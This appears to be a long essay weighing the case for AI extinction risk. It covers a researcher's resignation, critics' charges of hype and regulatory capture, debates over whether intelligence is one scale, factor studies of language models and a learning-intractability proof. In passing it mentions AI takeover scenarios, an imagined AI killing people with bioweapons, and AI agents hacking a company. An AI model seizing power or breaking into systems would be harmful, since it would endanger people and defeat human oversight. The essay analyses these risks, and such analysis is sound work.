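On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a "marketing stunt". According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

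Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that he did not accuse either company of faking its safety work, but thought the work was inadequate given the pressure to compete. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make that decision alone. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that people under pressure to race have to cut corners. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he also suspected "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing ahead.

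Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

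Hubinger considers the current risks from AI low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. A Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, adds that his real concern is superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement. His estimate therefore depends on the amplification premise, and anyone who doubts that premise should put the figure lower. The estimate is also a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation or experiment.

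### What the critics made of it

Bender and Hanna had already answered such warnings in their book *The AI Con*. They call people who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity "doomers" and those who expect it to save us "boosters". They describe the two groups as "two sides of the same coin", in a passage that Bender and colleagues quoted nine days after Coxon's posts. Both groups, Bender and Hanna argue, believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous, powerful and, if people make the right choices, beneficial.

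That description fits some company leaders. Barkett found that Altman and Amodei promise wonders and admit to dangers within a single essay. But it fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, because they want people to stop the development they supposedly consider inevitable. Senator Sanders, who agreed with Coxon, would likewise have no reason to propose a ban if he thought superintelligence was inevitable.

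Doomers and boosters do share the premise that AI will become very powerful, but people on opposite sides of a dispute often share a premise because it is correct. The generals who wanted hydrogen bombs and the campaigners who wanted to abolish them agreed that the bombs would work. Bender and Hanna therefore need a separate argument that the machine the doomers fear will not be built. They do offer one, which depends on their claim that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or even nonexistent.

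In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The term describes what Bender and Hanna suspect. A critic accepts a company's boasts about its product but presents the product as terrifying instead of marvellous. One of Vinsel's targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary in which social media companies appear to control their users' minds. The companies have good reason to let advertisers believe this, because advertisers want that kind of influence.

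Some of what Coxon wrote could pass for criti-hype. He predicted systems that would soon be able to "hack anything" and transform any field overnight, which sounds like marketing in an anxious tone. But criticism counts as criti-hype only if its claims are inflated, so applying the label doesn't show that they are. "Hack anything" is surely too strong, but AI agents can break into a real company's computers, as they did at Hugging Face in July.

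Timnit Gebru makes two further charges, distraction and regulatory capture. The headline of a Wired interview that Bender and colleagues recommend quotes Gebru as saying that all the talk of doom is "meant to distract us". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argues that Musk, Altman and Amodei market faulty, unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws.

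In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article for the magazine Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball finds it strange that a junior researcher could set off a political scramble by repeating warnings that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had given years before. He thinks this happened because journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and of using people's long familiarity with stories about intelligent machines. The presenter of the BBC programme *Newsnight* could only answer "Wow. Oh my god" when the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

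Ball is right that building a system does not make someone an authority on everything it might cause. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. That work gave him a good view of how quickly models improve, but no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous one or whether an attempt to seize power would work. Estimating the chance of extinction requires both kinds of knowledge. But if nobody is an expert on the whole question, that includes people who find the danger absurd, and Ball's proposal to argue about the framing instead of the probabilities leaves the reader without an estimate.

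Other writers put the accusation in more commercial terms. Richard Seymour, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, described warnings of doom as a sales pitch. Merchant thought that the extinction story was winning out over Trump's patriotic version of AI and leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asked whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

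These writers make claims about how warnings affect the public, where the warnings came from, and who gains from them. Such claims need evidence, and there is a fair amount for some of them.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting data so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about harms it already causes, such as bias, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about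 various risks.

The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. If frightening stories distracted readers from immediate harms, concern about bias or misinformation should have fallen among those who had just read them.

One limit of the experiments is that respondents can rate every danger highly, while a parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings and a newspaper only so many pages. Ball's complaint is about newspaper space and Gebru's is about legislation, so both could be right even though Hoes and Gilardi found no distraction among the public. Testing Ball's and Gebru's claims would require following newsrooms or committees over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank when extinction was in the news. A few headlines read in one sitting also cannot reproduce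 the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's posts.

Critics of hype, like doomers, can neglect present harms. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 complaint by Vinsel about academics who publicly denounce the injustices of technology. Vinsel found that they tend not to study those injustices, choosing instead the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet and which has not yet hurt anybody.

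In some cases the two sets of worries lead to the same policies. The security specialists Hall consulted for the Scientific American article *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. A rule that companies must properly isolate a model while testing its hacking skills would protect the next company in Hugging Face's position. It would also be among the first things someone afraid of superintelligence would ask for.

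### Which came first

The warnings are older than the AI companies, so they did not begin as those companies' marketing. Turing gave his warning in 1951 and Good gave his in 1965. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became MIRI. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the year before OpenAI was founded. Ball mentions the book himself, which is hard to reconcile with the article's subheading, where the extinction story is described as "imposed by the AI industry itself".

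The computer industry did exist in Turing's day, but such stories were of little use to it. Around 1960, IBM wanted to put computers in ordinary offices and worried that talk of thinking machines was frightening its customers. Its salespeople began assuring buyers that a computer could do only what people told it to do.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not invent the warnings about superintelligence to sell a product, since they were founded by people who already took the warnings seriously, or said they did. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he helped to found OpenAI to build it safely. In 2023 he credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind to get funding and with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and have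 presented their company ever since as the more careful one.

The dates show that AI companies did not invent the warnings, but not whether the warnings now help to sell AI. Companies can put an old and sincere idea to commercial use. Margarine makers, for example, did not invent the worry about heart disease, but they have used it in their advertising.

### Who gains and who pays

Large sums are at stake. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) put Amodei's fortune at $15.5 billion in August 2026. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

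A high valuation does not show that warnings helped to produce it. Nvidia, which makes the chips, became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025, and its head, Jensen Huang, has publicly complained about talk of doom. Investors evidently do not need warnings of extinction to buy shares in AI. The warnings might still help Anthropic, because a reputation for caution may attract nervous corporate customers and probably attracts researchers who would feel uneasy working elsewhere.

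It is harder to see how Hubinger's reply could have helped Anthropic. A weapons maker can boast of how deadly its product is because the product is meant to kill people other than the buyer. Hubinger said that the technology might kill the buyers too, and that his employer had no plan for controlling it, while the company was preparing to sell its shares. Plaintiffs can also quote such remarks in court, since a company whose staff predicted a danger cannot easily claim that it was unforeseen. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can test the critics' claim by checking whether the price tends to rise when an employee predicts catastrophe.

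People who leave in order to warn usually give something up. Coxon had worked in the industry for three years, but at Anthropic for only four months. Employees there must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, so he left without them. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still holds shares in OpenAI and could profit if talk of doom inflates the value of every AI company. But if he had wanted to get rich from a marketing campaign, he would surely have stayed until November to get his Anthropic shares as well.

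When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after a public outcry, and he kept the shares. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. These people may be mistaken, but it is hard to argue that they are warning about AI for commercial gain.

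Organisations that study AI risk from outside the companies are in a more awkward position. Redwood Research, which supplied one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies' stock listings. If so, a field meant to find fault with these companies will have more money if their shares do well. Gebru's doubts about the independence of such investigators are reasonable here. But the incentive does not obviously favour exaggerating the danger, since a funder whose wealth consists of AI shares might prefer its grantees to find that everything is under control.

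Amodei seems to recognise a similar problem among employees. Fore writes that Amodei has reportedly expressed concern about AI workers who put money before the mission, and that Anthropic now asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Candidates can presumably guess which answer the company wants, so the question may not reveal their motives.

### What the companies ask of governments

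Gebru's charge of regulatory capture is stronger than the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch. In May 2023, Altman told the United States Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Licensing favours established companies, which can afford the lawyers. But the following year, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety precautions for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

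In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it. Anthropic was already publishing such plans, so it gave up little by supporting the law. The same year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new political fund, with more than $100 million, to fight strict state AI laws.

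On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Brockman, Amodei, Musk, Huang and other executives joined Trump at the White House to sign a set of safety standards. The standards are voluntary, as Goodman points out in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026). Gebru's account predicts roughly this pattern of frightening public language followed by rules that no court will enforce. Anthropic had also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

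People who take the risk of extinction seriously have noticed this too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the danger is real and Anthropic's safety culture is still inadequate. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined a draft bill that leaked from the company in the autumn, and judged it stronger than a rival federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. The bill would also have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Gebru would probably agree with that verdict, though for different reasons. If warnings about superintelligence served the companies as neatly as Merchant suggests, their firmest believers would be poor critics of company lobbying, but Mowshowitz criticizes it persistently.

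The companies don't appear to share a single strategy. Some of them backed laws that others fought, and their executives paid for opposing campaigns. They do all prefer rules they find acceptable, but so do most industries, including those that don't warn of catastrophe. A company can also lobby for weak rules because it sincerely thinks that strong ones would let a more reckless rival take the lead. Coxon heard that reasoning inside the laboratories and came to distrust it. Legislators should distrust it too, because every company could use it as an excuse, but a company's use of it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

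### True warnings that make money

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of these gases, disputed the science for years, then supported international limits in 1986. By then it was well placed to sell substitutes, and limits on the old gases would create a market for them. Supporting regulation was very probably good for DuPont's profits, but the ozone layer was still being destroyed. Researchers established this by measuring ozone and chlorine over Antarctica, without needing to know DuPont's motives.

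Even conclusive proof that AI companies profit from talk of extinction would therefore weaken only their testimony. Concluding from it that the danger is unreal would be the genetic fallacy. Firms also have motives to deny risks, as DuPont's earlier conduct shows, and cigarette makers did so for decades. If a company could gain from either warning of a danger or denying it, its statements are weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

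The critics also have something to sell. Bender and colleagues put Bender and Hanna's own book first on their reading list, and further down they call it a great time to pre-order Gebru's. Merchant asks readers of his newsletter to pay for it, and Duran has a book and a podcast. If superintelligence came to seem real and urgent, demand for books that call it a con would presumably fall. The amounts are tiny beside $1.75 trillion, so it makes sense to discount an executive's word much more heavily than a critic's. But anyone who dismisses Hubinger's warning because of his employer's share price, and accepts Bender's reassurance without asking about royalties, is considering the financial motives of only one side.

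Personal sacrifice doesn't show that a warning is correct either. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the stochastic parrots paper, which the company wanted withdrawn. Google called her departure a resignation, and Gebru called it a firing. Coxon gave up his shares. Each lost something valuable for the sake of a warning, which is a good reason to think both are sincere. But Gebru says the talk of extinction is overblown and Coxon says it is not, so at least one of them made the sacrifice for a mistaken view.

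## Is there a general intelligence that machines can have more of?

We can't tell whether machines will outdo people by examining anyone's motives. The first dispute about the machines themselves is over the comparison premise, the claim that intelligence, or some set of capacities that matters, comes in degrees we can compare between people and machines. Many critics reply that there are many kinds of intelligence and no common scale for them. If they are right, it may be unclear what Good and Chalmers were predicting.

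### Kevin Kelly's five assumptions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, put this objection in an essay that calls superhuman AI a myth. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, attributes five assumptions to people who expect such an AI soon, and answers each of them:

1. AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate. Kelly replies that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.
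2. Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own. Kelly denies that people have one.
3. Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon. Kelly thinks cost will limit how closely they can copy it.
4. Intelligence can grow without limit. Kelly thinks every dimension of it has a limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. Kelly replies that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

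The first reply is the most important. Kelly complains that Bostrom, in his book, draws intelligence as a line from small animals up to geniuses, as if it were loudness in decibels. If there were such a line, people should be able to rank animals as different as a horse, an octopus and a gorilla along it, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at most of what people do well. Kelly expects engineers to build many new minds that are better than ours in some ways and worse in others, and would rather call them aliens than superhumans.

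Some of the other replies look weaker than they did in 2017. Kelly found no evidence then that AI's performance was growing exponentially by any measure. When he asked Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil answered that exponentially growing effort was adding ability one level at a time. METR's time horizons, which measure AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, have since grown exponentially. Kelly could object that task length does not measure intelligence, but his claim covered any measure of performance.

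Kelly also asks why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum, since speed and temperature have limits too. But an intelligence explosion only requires the limit to be some way above human intelligence. In Go, at least, people were not at the limit, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player.

Kelly's argument about silicon starts from the idea that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given unlimited time and memory. Real computers have neither, so he expects a mind running on chips to work differently from one running on brain tissue. He may be right, but he also considers this difference AI's chief asset, and Chalmers's argument is about what machines can do, however they do it.

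The fifth reply is aimed at what Kelly calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles, and biologists who study ageing have to wait for cells to age. The need for experiments seriously limits what a superintelligent machine could achieve in a week, though it is much less of a limit over 20 years.

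### Three systems and three tests

Kelly is right that there is no obvious single scale, but it does not follow that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Suppose three systems take three tests:

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, first test counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 65 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 90 | 90.0 | 91.3 |

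B beats A if the tests are weighted equally, but A beats B if the first test counts double. It makes no sense to ask which of the two is more able until somebody decides how much each test matters, and the same is probably true of Kelly's horse and octopus. But C is at least five points ahead of the others on every test, so its average is at least five points higher than theirs with any non-negative weights. Changing the units of a test cannot put C behind either, as long as a better performance still gets a higher score.

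*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, compares the objection that intelligence has no single scale to dismissing the idea of larger-than-human machines because "largeness" is ill-defined. It is hard to say whether a giraffe is larger than a hippopotamus, since one is taller and the other heavier, but a container ship is larger than both. Likewise, the argument for superintelligence requires only a machine that is better than people across many tasks, not a scale that ranks every possible mind.

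Kelly would deny that anyone can build C. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine meant to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. This is true when the budget is fixed. But a phone sold today takes better photographs than most digital cameras did in 2000, even though it also navigates and plays music. A machine could outdo people at everything without being the best possible machine for any one task, because it only has to beat a brain that evolved for other purposes and runs on about 20 watts.

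Real machines may outscore people on most tests and do worse on a few. Suppose a machine is 20 points ahead on 99 tests and 30 points behind on the last. People have the higher weighted average only if the last test gets more than 40 per cent of the total weight, since 0.6 × 20 equals 0.4 × 30. That would be a strange weight for most skills, but averages can also mislead. If a machine designs excellent experiments but cannot tell when one has gone wrong, that weakness may ruin the whole job, however high its average.

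The number of tasks at which a machine must outperform humans depends on the premise. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers nearly every field that matters. The amplification premise requires only the skills used to design AI, and a machine could have those without being good at, for example, comforting the bereaved.

### What the word "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling such a machine superhuman. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023 how a system with no capacity for conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". On this view, people who use the word have already reduced a human being to someone who performs tasks, and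 a machine that performs them faster can seem more than human only because of that reduction.

Vallor agrees with Bengio that putting powerful and unreliable AI into weapons and critical infrastructure is dangerous, and that governments urgently need to control such systems better. But she thinks he could argue for this without the word.

That seems right, and the word does encourage people to confuse ability with worth. A crane is superhuman at lifting, but nobody feels diminished by it, because few people think that lifting is what makes us human. Many do think that intelligence is what makes us human, and Stephen Cave's history of men who claimed authority because of their intelligence helps explain why. Somebody who hears that a machine is more intelligent than any person may wrongly conclude that it is also worth more.

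Proponents can, however, make the same forecast without using the word "intelligence". Chalmers considers only behaviour, so he can accept everything Vallor writes about feeling and self-awareness. Her view may even support Bostrom's argument. He fears something close to a machine that plans far better than people but has no empathy or moral sense, so anyone persuaded that machines lack these qualities should find the goals premise easier to accept.

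Vallor also writes that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system. This is still true if we count things like loving a child, but less true than it was in 2024 if she meant the range of paid desk work a person can do.

### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027* and was tired of Pinker calling people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that formal debates reward zingers and reduce complex questions to two sides. He apologised for any offence but still thought most doom scenarios preposterous, including the one in which a machine turns our bodies into paperclips.

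Pinker instead offered four written arguments, the first about intelligence. He accused the doomers of treating it as "a quantity of power" that can be extrapolated from animals to dull people, clever people, AI, and then a superintelligence that knows everything. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

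Few proponents' arguments require a machine to know everything. Bostrom's definition requires a machine to greatly exceed people, which it could do without knowing a great many things. The claim about mechanisms is true, but it is also true of people and mice, and people are still better than mice at most problems either can attempt.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his own argument needs only common sense. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, even if one can quibble over the meaning of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass people.

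The last step does not follow from the others, because a series can keep rising without ever reaching a given level, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but replies that nobody has a compelling argument for putting the limit at any particular point, including just below human ability. A limit there would certainly be a coincidence. But not knowing where the limit is also gives us no reason to be confident that it is far above us.

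A model that learns a skill only by imitating people might well stop improving once it imitates them perfectly, so for some skills it would not be a coincidence if machines stopped at human level. This is a better argument against Alexander than the one he answers, but it does not apply to skills that a model can practise on tasks with checkable results.

Alexander also went through Pinker's record. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, describes email exchanges that year in which both men discussed whether larger language models would keep improving. Aaronson recalled that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed, for example, that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one.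 Alexander expected larger models to get such questions right. By his account, Pinker guessed that they would not, and GPT-4 then answered them easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the models of the day could not tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially.

These misses are compatible with Pinker's view of intelligence, since one can think that intelligence has many parts and still expect all of them to improve. But they show that Alexander's cruder idea was useful. He did not know how developers would fix the trophy problem, but he expected models that were better in general to handle it better too. If intelligence were a poor way to think about language models, we would expect him to have had less success with the idea.

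Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length on 23 November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He begins with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He still holds that intelligence is a mechanism. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, awards Pinker the point for calling intelligence a mechanism and "not an elixir", then takes half of it back because he needed fifty pages.

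According to Robbins, Pinker dismissed Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". The phrase fairly describes how people arrive at such figures, but confidence that we will be fine can also be just a mood. Pinker also argued that machines depend on people for chips and electricity, which gives people some protection. This argument concerns the premise about power, and it would matter even if intelligence were a quantity machines could have more of. Alexander, however, expects people to hand their power over to machines.

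Robbins's subtitle, "Smarter at what?", is the right question to ask Alexander. He could answer with a list of skills, such as programming, translation and forecasting. Pinker could then ask why anyone should expect those skills to improve together. Researchers have some evidence about that.

### Whether abilities rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He attributed this to a general factor, which psychologists call *g*. To look for such a factor, researchers give many individuals several tests and calculate the largest share of the variation in scores that a single number for each individual could account for. With ten tests, that share would be about a tenth if the tests had nothing in common, and 100 per cent if they all measured exactly the same thing. In people, it is usually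 between 40 and 60 per cent.

Alexander points out that Pinker accepts that people have a general factor, and animals seem to have something similar. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks that made different demands on the senses and on movement. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland, whom Alexander cites, compared 62 primate species in 2011. They counted published reports of five behaviours, including tool use, deception and learning from others, and adjusted the counts for how much scientists had studied each species. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many reports of the others.

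Alexander's evidence about birds is weaker. He cites a 2014 study in which Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, but on only two tasks. In one, an animal had to go round to the open end of a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the food inside. Both tasks measured self-control, so the study cannot show whether different abilities go together.

Language models have a stronger general factor than people do, at least on the usual tests. In the largest study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, and the mathematics score was most closely tied to it. A statistical model with only this factor fitted the data poorly, so they added a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

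Later studies found even larger shares. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75 per cent across 156 models and ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for 19 models and five tests. The methods differ slightly, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

That 90 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because two of the five tests are mathematics tests and two others consist of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so one would expect their results to agree. When the researchers compared a programming test with a harder test of general knowledge that was not among the five, they found almost no correlation (0.04). But that figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few models. If it came from 19 models, the true value could easily be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.

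Others have found several factors instead of one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an analysis with separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. These abilities tended to rise together, but loosely enough that a model could be well ahead in one and not in another.

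Critics can also ask what the general factor measures. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) revives the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is "what the tests test", and objects that nobody has justified the assumption that it comes in quantities. He notes that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter once collected some 70 definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed. The 2026 study of 156 models gives this suspicion some support, because its researchers took the large factor partly as a sign that many popular tests measure the same thing. But the factor studies do justify a modest version of the assumption. For these models and these tests, one number can be used to predict a good deal about how a model will do, whether or not that number should be called intelligence.

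The reason the scores rise together matters more. Among children aged five to 15, vocabulary, arithmetic skill and shoe size rise together because all three increase with age. Newer language models have likewise had more computing power, more data and better training than older ones, which could raise all their scores at once. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's size, measured by its number of adjustable connections, accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

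A common cause of this kind is enough to support Alexander's argument. If developers keep adding resources, and resources raise every score, the models should get better at everything. It is not enough for Chalmers's version, in which rapid growth in one capacity improves the others. Children's arithmetic and foot size both increase with age, but teaching a child more arithmetic does not make their feet grow. To find out whether a machine that became much better at programming would also become better at biology, researchers would have to train models on one skill and measure how much the others improved.

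A factor found among models does not place people on the same scale either. METR's comparison found models much better at programming than at using ordinary software, whereas most people find using ordinary software far easier. A single score that predicts performance well for models could therefore predict it badly for people, and vice versa. This is why an exam result that would show a human candidate was ready to practise law does not show the same for a chatbot.

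Two models with the same overall score can also differ in particular skills. In the study of 156 models, the general factor left a quarter of the variation unexplained, and a particular job may depend on skills that the factor does not capture. One of the two models might then do that job much better than the other, which is roughly what Kelly and Pinker would expect. A single such result would not show that some ability must always lag behind, because the next model might be better at everything. Kelly's view would gain more support if the same weaknesses persisted through several generations of models while everything else improved.

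### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) present a mathematical proof that they think rules out reaching human-level AI by training models on data. They argue that machine learning could not find the right program in a realistic amount of time, so the AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" that give us a distorted picture of our own minds. They still find the idea that the mind is a kind of computer useful for studying people.

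The proof concerns an engineer working in ideal conditions, who can collect examples of what people do in various situations and use any learning method. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves as people might in new situations. The program only has to beat random guessing by a non-negligible margin.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that a method that could always do this efficiently would also solve a problem known to be "NP-hard". A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and almost no computer scientist believes such a method exists. The proof assumes that they are right and concludes that the engineer's task is intractable, meaning that the time it needs can grow explosively as the situations get more complicated. If the number of steps grows with the cube of a problem's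 size, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps. If the number doubles each time the size goes up by one, the same problem takes about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap between van Rooij and colleagues' proof and what they conclude from it. Their introduction is about examples of human behaviour, but the proof in their appendix allows the examples to follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn every such pattern, but not that human behaviour is one of the patterns that are hard to learn.

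No file compression program can shorten every possible file without losing information, because there are fewer short files than long ones. These programs can still shorten ordinary text, because it repeats many words and phrases. Human behaviour is also full of regularities, and a learning method needs only to exploit those.

To close the gap, someone would have to describe human behaviour precisely enough to prove that it is among the hard cases. Nobody has such a description, and Guerzhoy thinks there are fundamental barriers to any proof of this kind. He adds that he has not proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

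The proof by van Rooij and colleagues is about how the time a method needs grows as problems get larger. A method can work well up to some size and then become hopeless, so language models, which learned from human text and predict it far better than chance, are not strictly a counterexample. But the proof does not establish at what size this happens, so it cannot show that the systems of the next few years will be decoys.

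Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that learn to behave like people, which AlphaGo Zero did not. If imitating people were intractable, engineers could still build machines that surpass people at tasks where a computer can check the result.

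## What AI's mathematical results show about machine and human contributions

Research mathematics is among the most demanding kinds of work that a computer can check, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve some of its most famous open problems. These results test two of the critiques more strictly than any conversation with a chatbot can. If people merely read ability into machines, that ability should disappear when no person judges the work. Machines should also fail at problems nobody has solved if their ability comes only from the people whose writing they learned from.

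Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, and a computer can then check that every step follows. The check fails if a step is missing, however confident the argument sounds. But people still have to make sure that the theorem written in Lean is the one they wanted, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. For example, someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might accidentally define "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem would then be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

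### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft and forecast the weather, but mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. They call such a breakdown a singularity, or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Its official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them would settle the problem. Statements A and B hold that the flow always stays smooth when no force acts on it, while C and D hold that a smooth force can make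 some flow break down.

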